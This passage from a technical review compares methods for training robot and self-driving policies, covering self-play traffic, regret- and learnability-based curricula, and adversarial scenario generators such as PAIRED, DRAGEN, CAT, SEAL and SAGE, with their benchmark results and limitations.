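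*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates more of the scene. It takes roads from existing maps of Waymo scenes, the four nuPlan cities and five synthetic CARLA towns, then generates starting positions, destinations, vehicle sizes, driving dynamics and traffic-light timings. It also adds road users and obstacles that follow fixed rules, including parked cars, crashed vehicles, construction sites and jaywalking pedestrians. The learned policy therefore has to deal with traffic that isn't a copy of itself.

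A TerraZero policy scored 94.19 on the same nuPlan test where Gigaflow scored 93.8. The comparison slightly favours TerraZero, because this policy had trained on nuPlan maps and Gigaflow's had not. On InterPlan, which adds rare hazards such as construction sites, accidents and jaywalkers to nuPlan scenes, the TerraZero policy scored 70.87, while the best earlier planner scored 63.66. The policy had practised with all three of these hazards. This shows that broad variation can prepare a policy for rare events that the designer thought to include, but it gives little evidence of how the policy would handle hazards that nobody anticipated.

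A separate experiment tests new maps more directly. The team trained five policies on different sets of roads and tested each on Waymo scenes and in the four nuPlan cities. The policy trained on just five CARLA towns had an average safety score of 0.722, compared with 0.740 for the best policy, although the other four had trained on far more scenes. A policy trained only on American cities drove about as realistically in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, as one whose training included Singapore. Each combination of training roads and test location used only about 100 scenes, so the experiment could easily miss small differences. In the safety test, the other vehicles replayed recordings, so they did not react to the policy.

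This is probably compatible with the finding by Cornelisse and colleagues that thousands of scenes are better than ten, because a town contains far more variety than a scene. Each Waymo scene in their experiment lasted nine seconds and took its starting positions and destinations from a recording. A CARLA town is a whole road network, on which TerraZero generates new journeys and traffic in every episode. The number of maps is therefore a poor measure of coverage unless we also know how much variety each one contains.

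*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) trained policies only on a map of Tartu, in Estonia, using ideas from Gigaflow. The policies fell short of Gigaflow on CARLA and Waymax, partly because they ignored stop signs and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. A single town may still be too little, but these two failures look more like problems with the reward and the traffic than with the road layout, so adding more towns might not have fixed them.

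### More practice against the same drivers

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) mainly object that self-play driving policies rely on cooperative traffic. Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, tests a policy in the same scenes with different kinds of traffic. They trained self-play policies for up to 100 billion steps and tested them at intervals. The policies caused almost no collisions with self-play traffic. With cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple rule for keeping a safe distance, the at-fault collision rate was about ten times higher and did not steadily fall with more training.

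The table gives scores out of 100 on 1,000 scenes chosen for their difficult interactions. A policy scores above zero in a scene only if it reaches its destination without leaving the road or causing a collision, and it scores higher if its driving is smooth and well positioned. The self-play figures are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations.

| Traffic in the test | Self-play policy | PDM-Closed |
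| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play policy | 59.5 ± 1.4 | 29.2 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 45.1 ± 2.6 | 24.1 |
| SMART, a model that imitates human traffic | 47.2 ± 2.2 | 30.4 |
| Cautious drivers | 40.1 ± 2.6 | 8.4 |
| Replayed human traffic | 37.1 ± 3.1 | 20.7 |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the self-play policy overfitted to its training traffic. Its score drops by 24% when cars following the Intelligent Driver Model replace self-play traffic, but the score of PDM-Closed, which has no training to overfit to, also drops, by 18%. Some kinds of traffic are harder to drive in, so the scores alone are weaker evidence of overfitting than they look. The tenfold difference in collisions is more convincing. The self-play policy still performed much better than PDM-Closed with every kind of traffic in these difficult scenes, so overfitting had not erased its advantage.

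The objection applies to scale more than to variety. These policies were trained with a fixed reward and mostly met drivers like themselves, so extra training steps added practice but few new situations. Similarly, extra demonstrations in familiar rooms stopped helping the robot arms. Distelzweig and colleagues themselves credit Gigaflow's random reward weights with narrowing the gap, but note that the method needs an enormous amount of training and carefully chosen weights. They did not test Gigaflow's policy against their different kinds of traffic, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

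### Adding a mild adversary to self-play

Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, tried to get more useful variety from a much smaller training run. At the start of each episode, their program makes half of the vehicles probing agents and leaves the rest to drive normally. A probing agent earns the usual driving reward plus a bonus for making its three nearest neighbours less certain:

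bonus = ⅓ × the sum, over the three neighbours, of [ U(t) − U(t − 1) ]

U(t) is a neighbour's uncertainty at time step t. The program estimates it by running the neural network five times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the outputs differ. The bonus depends on the change in uncertainty, so a probing agent gains nothing by staying near a driver whose uncertainty is already high. The agent acts as a mild adversary because it looks for the policy's weak points but earns no reward for causing a crash. In testing, every vehicle the policy controls drives normally.

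Marvi and colleagues compared this with ordinary self-play and three other ways of making drivers more varied. Their term "diversity tax" means the driving performance a policy loses when it also has to learn varied behaviour. All the policies trained on Waymo scenes, and none trained on nuPlan or on Argoverse 2, another collection of recorded driving. The table shows scores in per cent, averaged over four random seeds, with standard deviations.

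| Training method | Waymo, new scenes | nuPlan | Argoverse 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary self-play | 99.29 ± 0.08 | 97.97 ± 0.57 | 78.03 ± 2.79 |
| Probing agents | 99.41 ± 0.08 | 99.12 ± 0.32 | 82.39 ± 0.68 |
| Distinct driving styles | 98.36 ± 0.18 | 97.16 ± 0.75 | 75.00 ± 2.88 |
| Varied randomness in actions | 98.33 ± 0.25 | 95.67 ± 0.25 | 76.92 ± 0.93 |
| Random reward weights, as in Gigaflow | 94.70 ± 0.70 | 91.82 ± 1.91 | 69.44 ± 2.30 |

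The three other methods all scored lower than ordinary self-play on Waymo, by between 0.9 and 4.6 percentage points. They also did worse on the two unfamiliar datasets, so variety for its own sake did not improve transfer in this experiment. Training with probing agents beat ordinary self-play on the same metric, by 0.12 points on Waymo, 1.15 on nuPlan and 4.36 on Argoverse 2.

However, these gains don't mean that the policy drives more safely. The policy trained with probing agents collided slightly more often than the ordinary one on Waymo (2.25% compared with 1.92%) and about as often on nuPlan (9.53% and 9.61%) and Argoverse 2 (9.84% and 9.66%). Most of the improvement came from reaching the destination more often. Marvi and colleagues define success as reaching the goal without a collision, but a 99% success rate is impossible if 9.5% of the same episodes contain a collision, so the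 two measures must count different things. These nuPlan scores also can't be compared with the official ones for Gigaflow and TerraZero, which also reflect factors such as comfort and speed limits.

The method depends on careful setup. Without a first phase of ordinary driving practice, the Waymo score fell to 98.84%, and without separate roles for probing and normal vehicles it fell to 99.18%, both below the score for ordinary self-play. The team ran these checks only on Waymo, so the results don't show which part of the method improved transfer.

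The poor result for random reward weights may reflect limited training, since Gigaflow succeeded with the same idea. This version varied only three weights and trained for 1.5 billion steps, whereas Gigaflow trained for more than a trillion. A policy that has to learn many driving styles may need much more practice to master normal driving. If so, the loss in normal driving performance would shrink with more training, and probing agents would be most useful to developers who cannot train at Gigaflow's scale. Marvi and colleagues did not test whether probing agents still help at that scale.

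## The case for scenarios that are hard but solvable

Marvi and colleagues' probing agents received no reward for causing a crash, so they had no incentive to create situations that no driver could escape. Pure minimax training gives the adversary that incentive. Suppose the adversary places the walls of a maze and receives more reward the worse the robot scores. It gets the most reward by building a maze with no exit, because the robot then scores zero whatever it does. When every action leads to zero, the learning algorithm has no better actions to favour, so the robot learns nothing.

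Limiting the adversary's strength can keep scenarios solvable, but the designer has to find the right limit. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) let an adversary twist the joints of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They raised the adversary's maximum force from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength over 300 rounds of training. The full-strength adversary drove the robot's reward to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training. The resulting policy also performed poorly when the team changed the robot's mass and friction.

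### Regret

Regret measures how much better a robot could have done in a given scenario. It is the best return that any policy could achieve there, minus the return that the robot policy obtains:

regret(π, ξ) = max over π′ of J(π′, ξ) − J(π, ξ)

As before, π is the robot policy, ξ is the scenario and J is the expected return; π′ is any possible policy. In two example mazes, reaching the exit earns 1 and anything else earns 0. If a maze has an exit, the robot reaches it in 40% of attempts.

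| Maze | Best achievable return | Robot's return | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With an exit | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Without an exit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimises the robot's return builds mazes with no exit. Maximising regret instead leads it to build solvable mazes from which the robot can still learn.

Regret also changes which robot policy counts as best. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, a useless policy scores 0 in two scenarios, while a capable policy scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second, where success is impossible. Ranking the policies by their worst score favours the useless one, 0 to −1. Minimax regret instead selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. This is the capable policy, whose largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for the useless one.

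### PAIRED

Regret is easy to define but hard to calculate, because the best achievable return is unknown in most scenarios. Dennis and colleagues proposed a method called PAIRED, which estimates it by having a second robot attempt the same scenario. Three policies learn together. The protagonist is the robot policy that the developer wants to use, the antagonist is a second robot policy with the same abilities, and the adversary designs the mazes. Training repeats these steps:

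1. The adversary places the start, the goal and up to 50 blocks on a grid.
2. Both robots attempt the maze several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this difference, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

In a maze with no exit, the protagonist and antagonist robots both score zero, so the adversary gets no reward. It gets a reward only for mazes that the antagonist handles better than the protagonist.

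The reward also steers the adversary towards mazes just beyond the protagonist's ability. An agent earns 1 − 0.9M/T for reaching the goal, where M is the number of steps taken and T is the limit. With a limit of 250 steps, the antagonist earns 0.91 for a maze it finishes in 25 steps and 0.28 for one that takes 200. If the protagonist fails in both mazes, the adversary earns more from the shorter one. Once the protagonist has mastered short mazes, the adversary has to build longer ones.

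Dennis and colleagues prove that if all three policies reach an equilibrium, with the adversary and the antagonist jointly playing their best response, the protagonist follows a minimax-regret policy. The proof does not guarantee that training reaches such an equilibrium.

The researchers then tested each method's policy zero-shot on hand-designed mazes, with 50 attempts per maze. The robot could see only a five-by-five window of squares. In a maze called Labyrinth, the PAIRED policy reached the goal in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for minimax training and 0% for domain randomisation. In a harder one called Maze, PAIRED succeeded in 18% of attempts and the other two methods never did. Randomly placed blocks hardly ever form long corridors, so random training had included almost nothing like these layouts. However, the team had used a different labyrinth and a different maze to help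 choose the training settings, so layouts of this type had some influence on training.

PAIRED is now mainly of historical interest. Later methods replaced its learned adversary with a simpler procedure that generates many scenarios at random, scores them and trains on the best. The quality of the training depends on how the scenarios are scored.

### Estimates that favour easy scenarios

Two widely used methods of this kind are Prioritised Level Replay (PLR), which stores high-scoring scenarios and replays them, and ACCEL, which also makes small random changes to them. Both estimate regret without an antagonist, using a neural network that predicts the robot's future return from each state. One estimate, positive value loss, measures how far results exceed these predictions and ignores shortfalls. The other, maximum Monte Carlo, subtracts the predicted return from the best return the robot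 has achieved in the scenario.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked whether these estimates find useful scenarios. They built JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot half a metre wide uses laser range readings to cross maps 11 metres square. They collected 2,500 random maps, spread evenly across a trained policy's success rates from 0% to 100%. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the success rate and had no correlation with how much the robot could still learn. Positive value loss was weakly related to how much the robot could still learn, but was so noisy that it also gave high scores to maps the robot had already mastered.

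As a result, PLR and ACCEL, which are meant to find the robot's weaknesses, spent much of their training on easy scenarios. The robot's average success rate in their stored scenarios was between 84% and 97%, depending on the method and the estimate. In at least half of the stored scenarios, its success rate was typically 95% or more.

### Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues suggest replacing estimated regret with learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the robot's success rate in a scenario. Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and so gives the robot behaviour to reinforce, and 1 − p is the room for improvement. The table compares learnability with true regret in a solvable scenario where success earns 1 and failure earns 0.

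| Success rate p | Learnability p(1 − p) | Regret 1 − p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two measures differ most on solvable scenarios in which the robot always fails. Regret ranks these highest, while learnability gives them no more priority than impossible ones. Using learnability avoids having to find out which scenarios are solvable, but it can discard useful practice. If the robot's true success rate on a scenario is 5%, there is about a 60% chance that ten attempts will all fail (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), making the scenario look impossible.

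In the navigation experiments, Sampling for Learnability ran the current policy on 5,000 random maps without training it, calculated the learnability of each as p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate, and kept the 100 highest-scoring maps. The robot trained on those for 50 updates before the method selected a new set. The selected scenarios had an average learnability of 0.22, close to the maximum of 0.25. The average for all the random scenarios sampled was 0.01, so a robot that trains on random scenarios gets little practice on those it can solve only some of the time.

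The exact formula seems to matter less than avoiding the extremes. Moving the peak of the score from a 50% success rate to 60% slightly improved the robot's performance, but a peak at 99% gave poor results. In the navigation task, even treating all scenarios with a success rate strictly between 0% and 100% as equally useful beat the regret-based methods.

### Performance in the worst cases

An average success rate can hide a small group of scenarios in which a robot usually fails. Suppose a robot succeeds 95% of the time in each of 90 scenarios and 20% of the time in each of another ten. Its mean success rate is

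(90 × 95% + 10 × 20%) / 100 = 87.5%

This robot's conditional value at risk (CVaR), its average success rate over the worst tenth of scenarios, is only 20%. A second robot that succeeds 87.5% of the time in every scenario has the same mean success rate but a CVaR of 87.5%. The second robot may be a much better choice for a warehouse with one awkward loading bay.

Rutherford and colleagues measured CVaR on 10,000 random maps, after removing those with no route to the goal. They ran each policy ten times per map, picked out the maps where it did worst and ran it on those maps again. Some maps enter the worst group through bad luck, so scoring the policy on the first runs would make it look worse than it is.

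With a single robot, learnability sampling and random sampling had similar success rates over all 10,000 maps. Learnability sampling did better on the worst maps, over a wide range of cut-offs for which maps counted as worst, and on a set of difficult maps designed by hand. This kind of training therefore seems to help mainly with rare, awkward layouts, and the mean success rate alone would not have shown most of the benefit.

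When four robots trained together, the regret-based methods did no better than random sampling, and learnability sampling beat both. Every method received the same number of training updates, but learnability sampling also had to score thousands of maps. Its runs took about 25 hours, compared with 18 for ACCEL, so its lead might shrink if all methods had equal computing time.

A further experiment supports choosing maps by regret but confirms that the estimates of regret are poor. One version of the method used only solvable maps and scored them by 1 − p, which is close to true regret in this task. It performed about as well as learnability sampling. When the random maps included unsolvable ones, the same score worked badly because it favoured maps that the robot could never complete.

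All of these results come from simulation. The 10,000 test maps were held out from training, but they came from the same generator as the training maps, so they were not out-of-distribution. The hand-designed maps are a better test of new layouts, though they contain no new types of object.

### Better ways to use regret

If poor estimates are the problem, regret should do well where a program can calculate it exactly. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, tested this in Minigrid, a family of simple grid mazes similar to those in the PAIRED experiments. Their adversary is a list of probabilities, one for each stored scenario, and it maximises

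y₁s₁ + y₂s₂ + … + αH(y)

Here yᵢ is the probability of choosing scenario i, and sᵢ is its score, which can be regret or learnability. H(y) is the entropy of the probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal, and α sets the weight of the entropy term. This term keeps the adversary from always choosing the scenario with the highest score, and makes the best probabilities proportional to exp(sᵢ/α). For the two mazes in the earlier example, with regrets of 0.6 and 0 and α = 0.3, the adversary would choose the maze with an exit about 88% of the time.

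Under certain assumptions, training with regret as the score provably finds a policy that small adjustments can barely improve. This guarantee is weaker than a guarantee of finding the best policy, but PAIRED lacked even this one. The practical version of the method drops some of the assumptions, for instance by replacing stored scenarios during training.

On the worst solvable mazes, this method with true regret clearly beat every other method tested, including learnability sampling. In XLand-Minigrid, a harder set of grid tasks where true regret is unknown, it improved on earlier methods only when it used learnability as the score. Regret may therefore be the better target when a program can compute it, and learnability the safer choice otherwise. Few robot tasks allow a program to calculate regret exactly, and Monette and colleagues did not test the navigation task from *No Regrets*.

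Even exact regret can be misleading when the robot lacks information. Suppose two corridors look identical, but one leads to the goal and the other to a drop. A policy that happens to turn the right way scores 1, but a robot that cannot tell the corridors apart will average 0.5 however long it trains. The adversary may keep choosing this scenario because the regret stays at 0.5. Learnability has the same weakness, because a success rate stuck at 50% gives the highest possible score. Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to tasks with a pass-or-fail result and no randomness in the simulator, which excludes many realistic robot scenarios.

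Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, tried to improve the estimate itself. They point out that hard scenarios tend to go worse than the robot's predictions, while positive value loss counts only the moments that go better. Maximum Monte Carlo needs at least one very good attempt, which is unlikely in a hard scenario. Their alternative starts from a lower limit on regret:

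regret ≥ max over t of [ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹rₜ₋₁ + γᵗV(sₜ) ] − V(s₀)

V(s) is the current policy's expected return from state s, and sₜ is the state at time step t. Suppose the expected return is 0.3 at the start, and the robot then happens to reach a position where it is 0.8. Ignoring the discount factor, a policy that went there deliberately would earn at least 0.8, so the regret is at least 0.5. This lower bound holds only if the simulator has no randomness and V is accurate. In practice V is a learned estimate that can be too high, so the method gives a score of zero to any scenario the robot has never solved.

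Mead and colleagues tested this on grid mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the robot can ignore both, but in a few it has to fetch the key first. With the new estimate, PLR did much better on held-out mazes that require the key than it did with either old estimate, while learnability sampling did poorly. They suggest that learnability misses useful information because it depends only on whether an attempt succeeds. Another likely reason is that any method relying on random generation will rarely come across a maze that requires the key.

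The best results came from a learned adversary that builds the maze as the robot explores it. Its lead grew when the training mazes expanded from 13 squares across to 17 and 21. A learned adversary may therefore be worth using when useful scenarios are too rare to find by chance. This one took about four times as long to train as the methods that rely on random generation, and it has worked only in grid worlds, where the program can easily determine which squares the robot sees.

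### Solvable dangers on the road

In traffic, the equivalent of a maze with no exit is a crash that the driver cannot avoid, such as a car swerving into the robot's side from the next lane. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, trained an adversary to avoid such cases while keeping its scenarios dangerous. Their method, AlignADV, first prepares the adversary:

1. A model that predicts traffic proposes 32 possible paths for a nearby vehicle.
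2. A rule-based expert driver, which receives the other vehicles' future movements in advance, attempts each resulting scenario. The scenario counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of its route.
3. The program pairs solvable paths with unsolvable ones and adjusts the model to make the solvable path in each pair more likely.

The adjustment reduced the number of unsolvable scenarios from 606 to 20 in a sample of roughly 15,000, raising the solvable share from 96.05% to 99.87%. The scenarios remained about as dangerous. The average shortest time to collision, which measures how close the vehicles come to crashing, was 0.58 seconds both before and after.

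During training, a second neural network predicts the robot's success rate p in each stored scenario without running a simulation. The program then chooses scenarios with probability proportional to 1 − p. Mei and colleagues describe the method as guided by learnability, but this formula is closer to regret. It gives the most weight to scenarios in which the robot always fails, while the learnability score, p(1 − p), gives them none. In the navigation task, the same formula worked only after the researchers removed the unsolvable maps. The adjusted adversary does roughly the same here.

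The team trained policies on 382 recorded Waymo scenes and tested them on another 98. AlignADV needed as little as 59% of the comparison methods' training steps. Its policies also had fewer collisions and completed more of their routes, both in ordinary traffic and against adversarial vehicles. The test scenes came from the same collection as the training scenes, so the result is evidence of how the policies handle new traffic situations similar to those they trained on.

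It's less clear how much solvability contributed. Only about 4% of the proposed scenarios were unsolvable, which seems too few to explain a large saving by themselves. The share may have been higher during training, because the adversary picks the path most likely to cause a collision. The expert is also an imperfect test of solvability. Because it receives future movements in advance, it may solve a scenario that no driver could survive by reacting, and its fixed rules may fail in one that a better driver could handle.

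### Working up from easy scenarios

Another way to keep scenarios solvable is to start with easy ones and make them harder only as the robot improves. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) does this with a method called PATH. Each training sequence begins with an empty grid or nearly flat ground. When the robot reaches a required score, the program makes the scenario slightly harder, for instance by adding one to five blocks. If the robot doesn't reach that score after a set amount of practice, the program abandons the sequence and starts a new one. In a second phase, PATH concentrates on scenarios with high estimated regret.

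Liu and Chen compared PATH with random training, PLR and ACCEL after the same number of updates. They used grid mazes and a simulated two-legged walker that must cross gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. The table shows average success rates over five training runs.

| Test | Random training | PLR | ACCEL | PATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 random grids | 95.0% | 97.7% | 97.6% | 99.4% |
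| Ten hand-made grids | 66% | 79% | 84% | 98% |
| 1,000 random walker terrains | 1% | 2% | 4% | 11% |

The walker result is the strongest evidence here against relying on random variation alone. Random training drew its terrains from the same range as the test, yet the walker could cross only 1% of the test terrains. Most terrains in that range were far beyond its ability, so it probably spent most of its training falling over. An 11% success rate is still low, although some of the terrains may be impossible for any policy. On five separate types of test terrain, PATH reached a normalised return of about 90%, while ACCEL stayed below 60%.

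The methods differed by only a few percentage points on random grids, which were much easier, and by more on the hand-made grids. The hand-made grid results also cast some doubt on the size of PAIRED's original lead. Robots trained on random grids solved a labyrinth in 60% of attempts and a maze in 33%, whereas in the PAIRED experiments they had failed every attempt at similar layouts. The studies differed in how they trained the robot and generated random grids, so the older baseline may have been weak.

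PATH's gains on the grids came from the gradual increase in difficulty, not from regret, because training ended before the second phase began. On the walker terrains, the second phase started after 8,000 of the 20,000 updates, and policies trained with both phases solved more random terrains than those trained with either alone. Liu and Chen did not compare PATH with learnability sampling, which also avoids scenarios that are too hard but doesn't require the designer to define what makes one scenario harder than another. That definition is simple to write for a grid, where the program can add blocks, but harder for a warehouse where the difficulty comes from unfamiliar machines or from how people move.

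## The case for realistic adversaries and objects

A scenario can be hard and solvable but never happen. A car that spins on the spot in front of a robot may leave enough room to steer around it, so the scenario could score highly on regret or learnability, but no driver behaves like that. Practising against it may waste training time or teach the robot to expect the wrong things of other cars. On this view, an adversary helps in the real world only if its scenarios could occur there, so its search should stay close to real data.

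Real data alone contains few hard cases, because recordings of ordinary driving include few dangerous moments and most everyday objects are easy to pick up. Researchers therefore train a generative model on real or realistic examples, then search its outputs for those that make the robot fail.

### Searching near the training objects

Ren and Majumdar (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, introduced an early method of this kind called DRAGEN. Where domain randomisation uses one fixed distribution of scenarios, DRAGEN considers many distributions close to the training data and optimises the average result over the worst of them:

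min over π of max over P of E[ C(π, z) ], with z drawn from P and W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ

C is the robot's cost, which is high when it does badly. Each object is represented by a list of numbers, z. P₀ is the distribution of the training objects, P is any other distribution, and ρ limits how far apart the two may be. The Wasserstein distance W measures that separation:

W(P, P₀) = min over H of E[ ‖z − z₀‖ ], with (z, z₀) drawn from H

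H is a plan for turning one distribution into the other by pairing each original object z₀ with a new one z. If each distribution were a heap of earth, W would be the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by the distance it moves. The Wasserstein ball around the training data contains every distribution within distance ρ of it.

Suppose we describe a mug only by the width of its opening, and the training set contains mugs of 8, 9 and 10 cm. Narrowing every mug by 1 cm gives a distance of 1, and so does narrowing one mug by 3 cm. With ρ = 1, an adversary could do either, but not narrow all three mugs by 3 cm.

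For a robot arm that learns to grasp, DRAGEN works as follows:

1. A neural network called an encoder compresses each object's shape into 128 numbers, which give its position in a latent space. A decoder turns any position back into a shape, and positions near the training objects tend to produce plausible ones.
2. The simulator measures how hard each object is for the current policy, using the lowest friction at which the robot can lift it.
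3. Another network learns to predict this cost from the 128 numbers. Training limits how sharply the prediction can change over a short distance, so that distances in the latent space reflect differences that matter for grasping.
4. The program selects some of the objects and moves each one through the latent space in the direction that raises its predicted cost.
5. The decoder produces the new shapes, and the policy trains on the enlarged collection. The cycle then repeats, for 30 rounds in total.

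Searching the exact Wasserstein ball is impractical, so step 4 uses a penalty for distance. From each starting object z₀, the program tries to increase

Ĉ(z) − λ‖z − z₀‖

where Ĉ is the predicted cost and λ sets the size of the penalty. An object can therefore move any distance if the rise in cost is large enough. In practice, the program stops once the predicted cost has risen by a chosen fraction of its range.

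That stopping point affects how well the policy generalises. In a second task, the policy had to balance a simulated pendulum using an attached camera's view of a handwritten digit. For the digit 6, it scored 0.842 on a new set of handwriting when the target rise was 20% of the range, but 0.654 at 40% and 0.514 at 50%. Training with no generated pictures scored 0.733, so the adversary helped at 20% but hurt at 40% and 50%.

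For the grasping test, Ren and Majumdar split objects from 60 categories into 255 for training and 205 for testing. They apparently split them by category, which would make the test objects new types, not just new examples of the training types. They also tried the policies on a real arm with 40 everyday objects. The table shows the share of successful grasps.

| Objects added to training | New objects in simulation | Everyday objects, real arm |
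| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.8% | 84.2% |
| Random combinations of simple shapes | 81.4% | 90.0% |
| EGAD, a published set of varied and difficult shapes | 83.1% | 90.8% |
| DRAGEN | 87.7% | 96.7% |

The simulation figures come from one of three test conditions and are averaged over ten training runs. On the real arm, the team tested three policies per method, for a total of 120 grasps per method, so DRAGEN's lead over EGAD is seven grasps. The random shapes looked nothing like real objects but still improved success on new ones, so extra training objects can help even if they aren't realistic.

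The pendulum task helps separate the effect of realism from that of adversarial search. In one comparison, the program moved pictures through the latent space in random directions, about as far as DRAGEN did. Averaged over seven digits, the score was 0.666 with no added pictures, 0.681 with random moves and 0.727 with DRAGEN. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from searching for harmful variations. However, the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the search, because the random version also lacked the cost predictor that shapes the latent space, and its pictures were of lower quality.

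### Choosing among plausible paths

In driving, the adversary usually controls the path of one nearby vehicle. The generative model is a traffic model, trained on recordings to predict what road users will do next. A common baseline is CAT (Closed-loop Adversarial Training), which Linrui Zhang and colleagues published in 2023. Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, describe how it chooses a path:

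1. The traffic model receives the map and the first second of a recorded Waymo scene, then proposes 32 paths for the adversary's vehicle over the next eight seconds.
2. The program compares each path with the robot's own paths in its last five attempts at the scene.
3. It chooses the path that would have hit the robot in the most attempts, at the earliest moment. If no path would have hit it, the program chooses the one that came closest.

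All 32 paths come from a model of real traffic, but always choosing the most dangerous one favours odd behaviour. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) note in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* that CAT's vehicles sometimes spin in place. The vehicle also keeps to its chosen path whatever the robot does.

Stoler and colleagues' method, SEAL, changes how the adversarial vehicle's path is chosen and how the vehicle follows it. A neural network scores each path by how close it is likely to bring the vehicles to a collision and how much it is likely to make the robot change course, so a path that forces hard braking also counts as dangerous. The adversarial vehicle starts on the chosen path, then switches to a policy that reacts to the robot using short manoeuvres learned from simulated driving that led to collisions.

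The team trained robot policies with each method and counted an episode as a success if the robot reached its destination without hitting anyone or leaving the road. The table gives median success rates over four training runs. The hard recorded scenes are unaltered real scenes that the team selected for risky interactions.

| Training | Ordinary recorded scenes | Hard recorded scenes | CAT's scenarios | SEAL's scenarios |
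| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adversary | 48% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| CAT | 50% | 24% | 32% | 31% |
| SEAL | 59% | 38% | 42% | 38% |

CAT training taught the robot to avoid other vehicles, cutting its crash rate on CAT's own scenarios from 46% to 32%, but the robot left the road in 40% of episodes, up from 22%. This fits the idea that training on unrealistic attacks teaches unhelpful reactions.

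The hard recorded scenes are the most relevant test, because no adversary generated them. CAT's low score there may be partly due to chance. *RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the same set-up but reported means of 29.0% with no adversary, 29.5% with CAT and 36.5% with SEAL. On those figures, CAT made almost no difference. SEAL kept most of its lead, but its results varied by about 10 percentage points between runs.

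### Controlling the adversary's aggression

SEAL has one level of aggression, while SAGE, introduced by Nie and colleagues, lets the designer adjust the level without retraining the adversary. SAGE samples several paths from a traffic model and compares them in pairs. A path that obeys the limits of the road always beats one that does not. If both obey them, the path with the better combination of danger and realism wins. The traffic model then learns to make the winning paths more likely.

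Nie and colleagues train two copies of the model this way, one favouring danger and the other realism, and mix their parameters:

θ = (1 − λ)θ_real + λθ_adv

Here λ runs from 0 for the most realistic behaviour to 1 for the most aggressive. Against a car that replayed its recorded path, SAGE's most aggressive setting caused a collision in 76% of scenes, compared with 95% for CAT. Its penalty for unnatural behaviour was 1.4, compared with 8.9 for CAT, although SAGE has an advantage on this measure because its training discourages such behaviour. During robot training, λ and the share of episodes that contain an adversary both increase gradually.

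*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents a related method called ADV-0, in which the ideal adversary chooses a path y with probability proportional to

M(y) × exp(−J(π, y)/τ)

M(y) is the probability that the traffic model assigns to path y, and J(π, y) is the robot's return when the other vehicle follows it. The temperature τ controls how strongly the adversary prefers harmful paths. Suppose the model gives an ordinary lane change a probability of 90%, a sharp cut-in 10% and a wild swerve one in a million, and the robot's returns are 1, 0.7 and 0. With τ = 0.1, the adversary chooses the lane change 31% of the time, the cut-in 69% and the swerve less than 1%. The cut-in becomes much more common, but the swerve stays rare even though it gives the robot the lowest return.

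In experiments, τ = 0.1 worked better than values near zero, where the adversary almost always chose the worst path and probably overwhelmed the robot early in training. At τ = 5, the adversary chose paths almost at random. ADV-0 also updates the traffic model as the robot improves. Because ADV-0 targets the robot's whole return, it can exploit failures other than collisions, such as stalling at a junction.

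### Tests on other generators' scenarios

Nie and colleagues used a cross-play test to check whether their robot policies had overfitted to one generator's attacks. The table shows collision rates with the reported error ranges. The rule-based adversary follows a hand-written procedure.

| Robot trained with | SAGE's scenarios | CAT's scenarios | Rule-based scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAGE | 31% ± 2 | 30.7% ± 3.7 | 33.4% ± 3.8 |
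| CAT | 37% ± 4 | 29.8% ± 5.0 | 38.9% ± 4.4 |
| Rule-based adversary | 33% ± 2 | 34.8% ± 2.8 | 29.3% ± 4.3 |
| Recorded traffic only | 44% ± 6 | 45.4% ± 5.1 | 46.1% ± 4.6 |

Each adversarially trained policy had the lowest collision rate on its own generator's scenarios. On CAT's scenarios, the CAT-trained policy's rate was only 0.9 points lower than the SAGE-trained policy's, well within the error range, and the CAT-trained policy did noticeably worse on the other two sets. The SAGE-trained policy's collision rate stayed between 31% and 33% on all three sets.

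The overfitting was only partial, because all three adversarially trained policies beat the one trained on recorded traffic in every column. SAGE's more even results may also be due less to realism than to the range of aggression in its training, which Nie and colleagues credit, and the experiment did not separate the two. Driving slowly also lowers collision rates, and on SAGE's scenarios the policy trained with the rule-based adversary drove a third slower than the one trained with SAGE.

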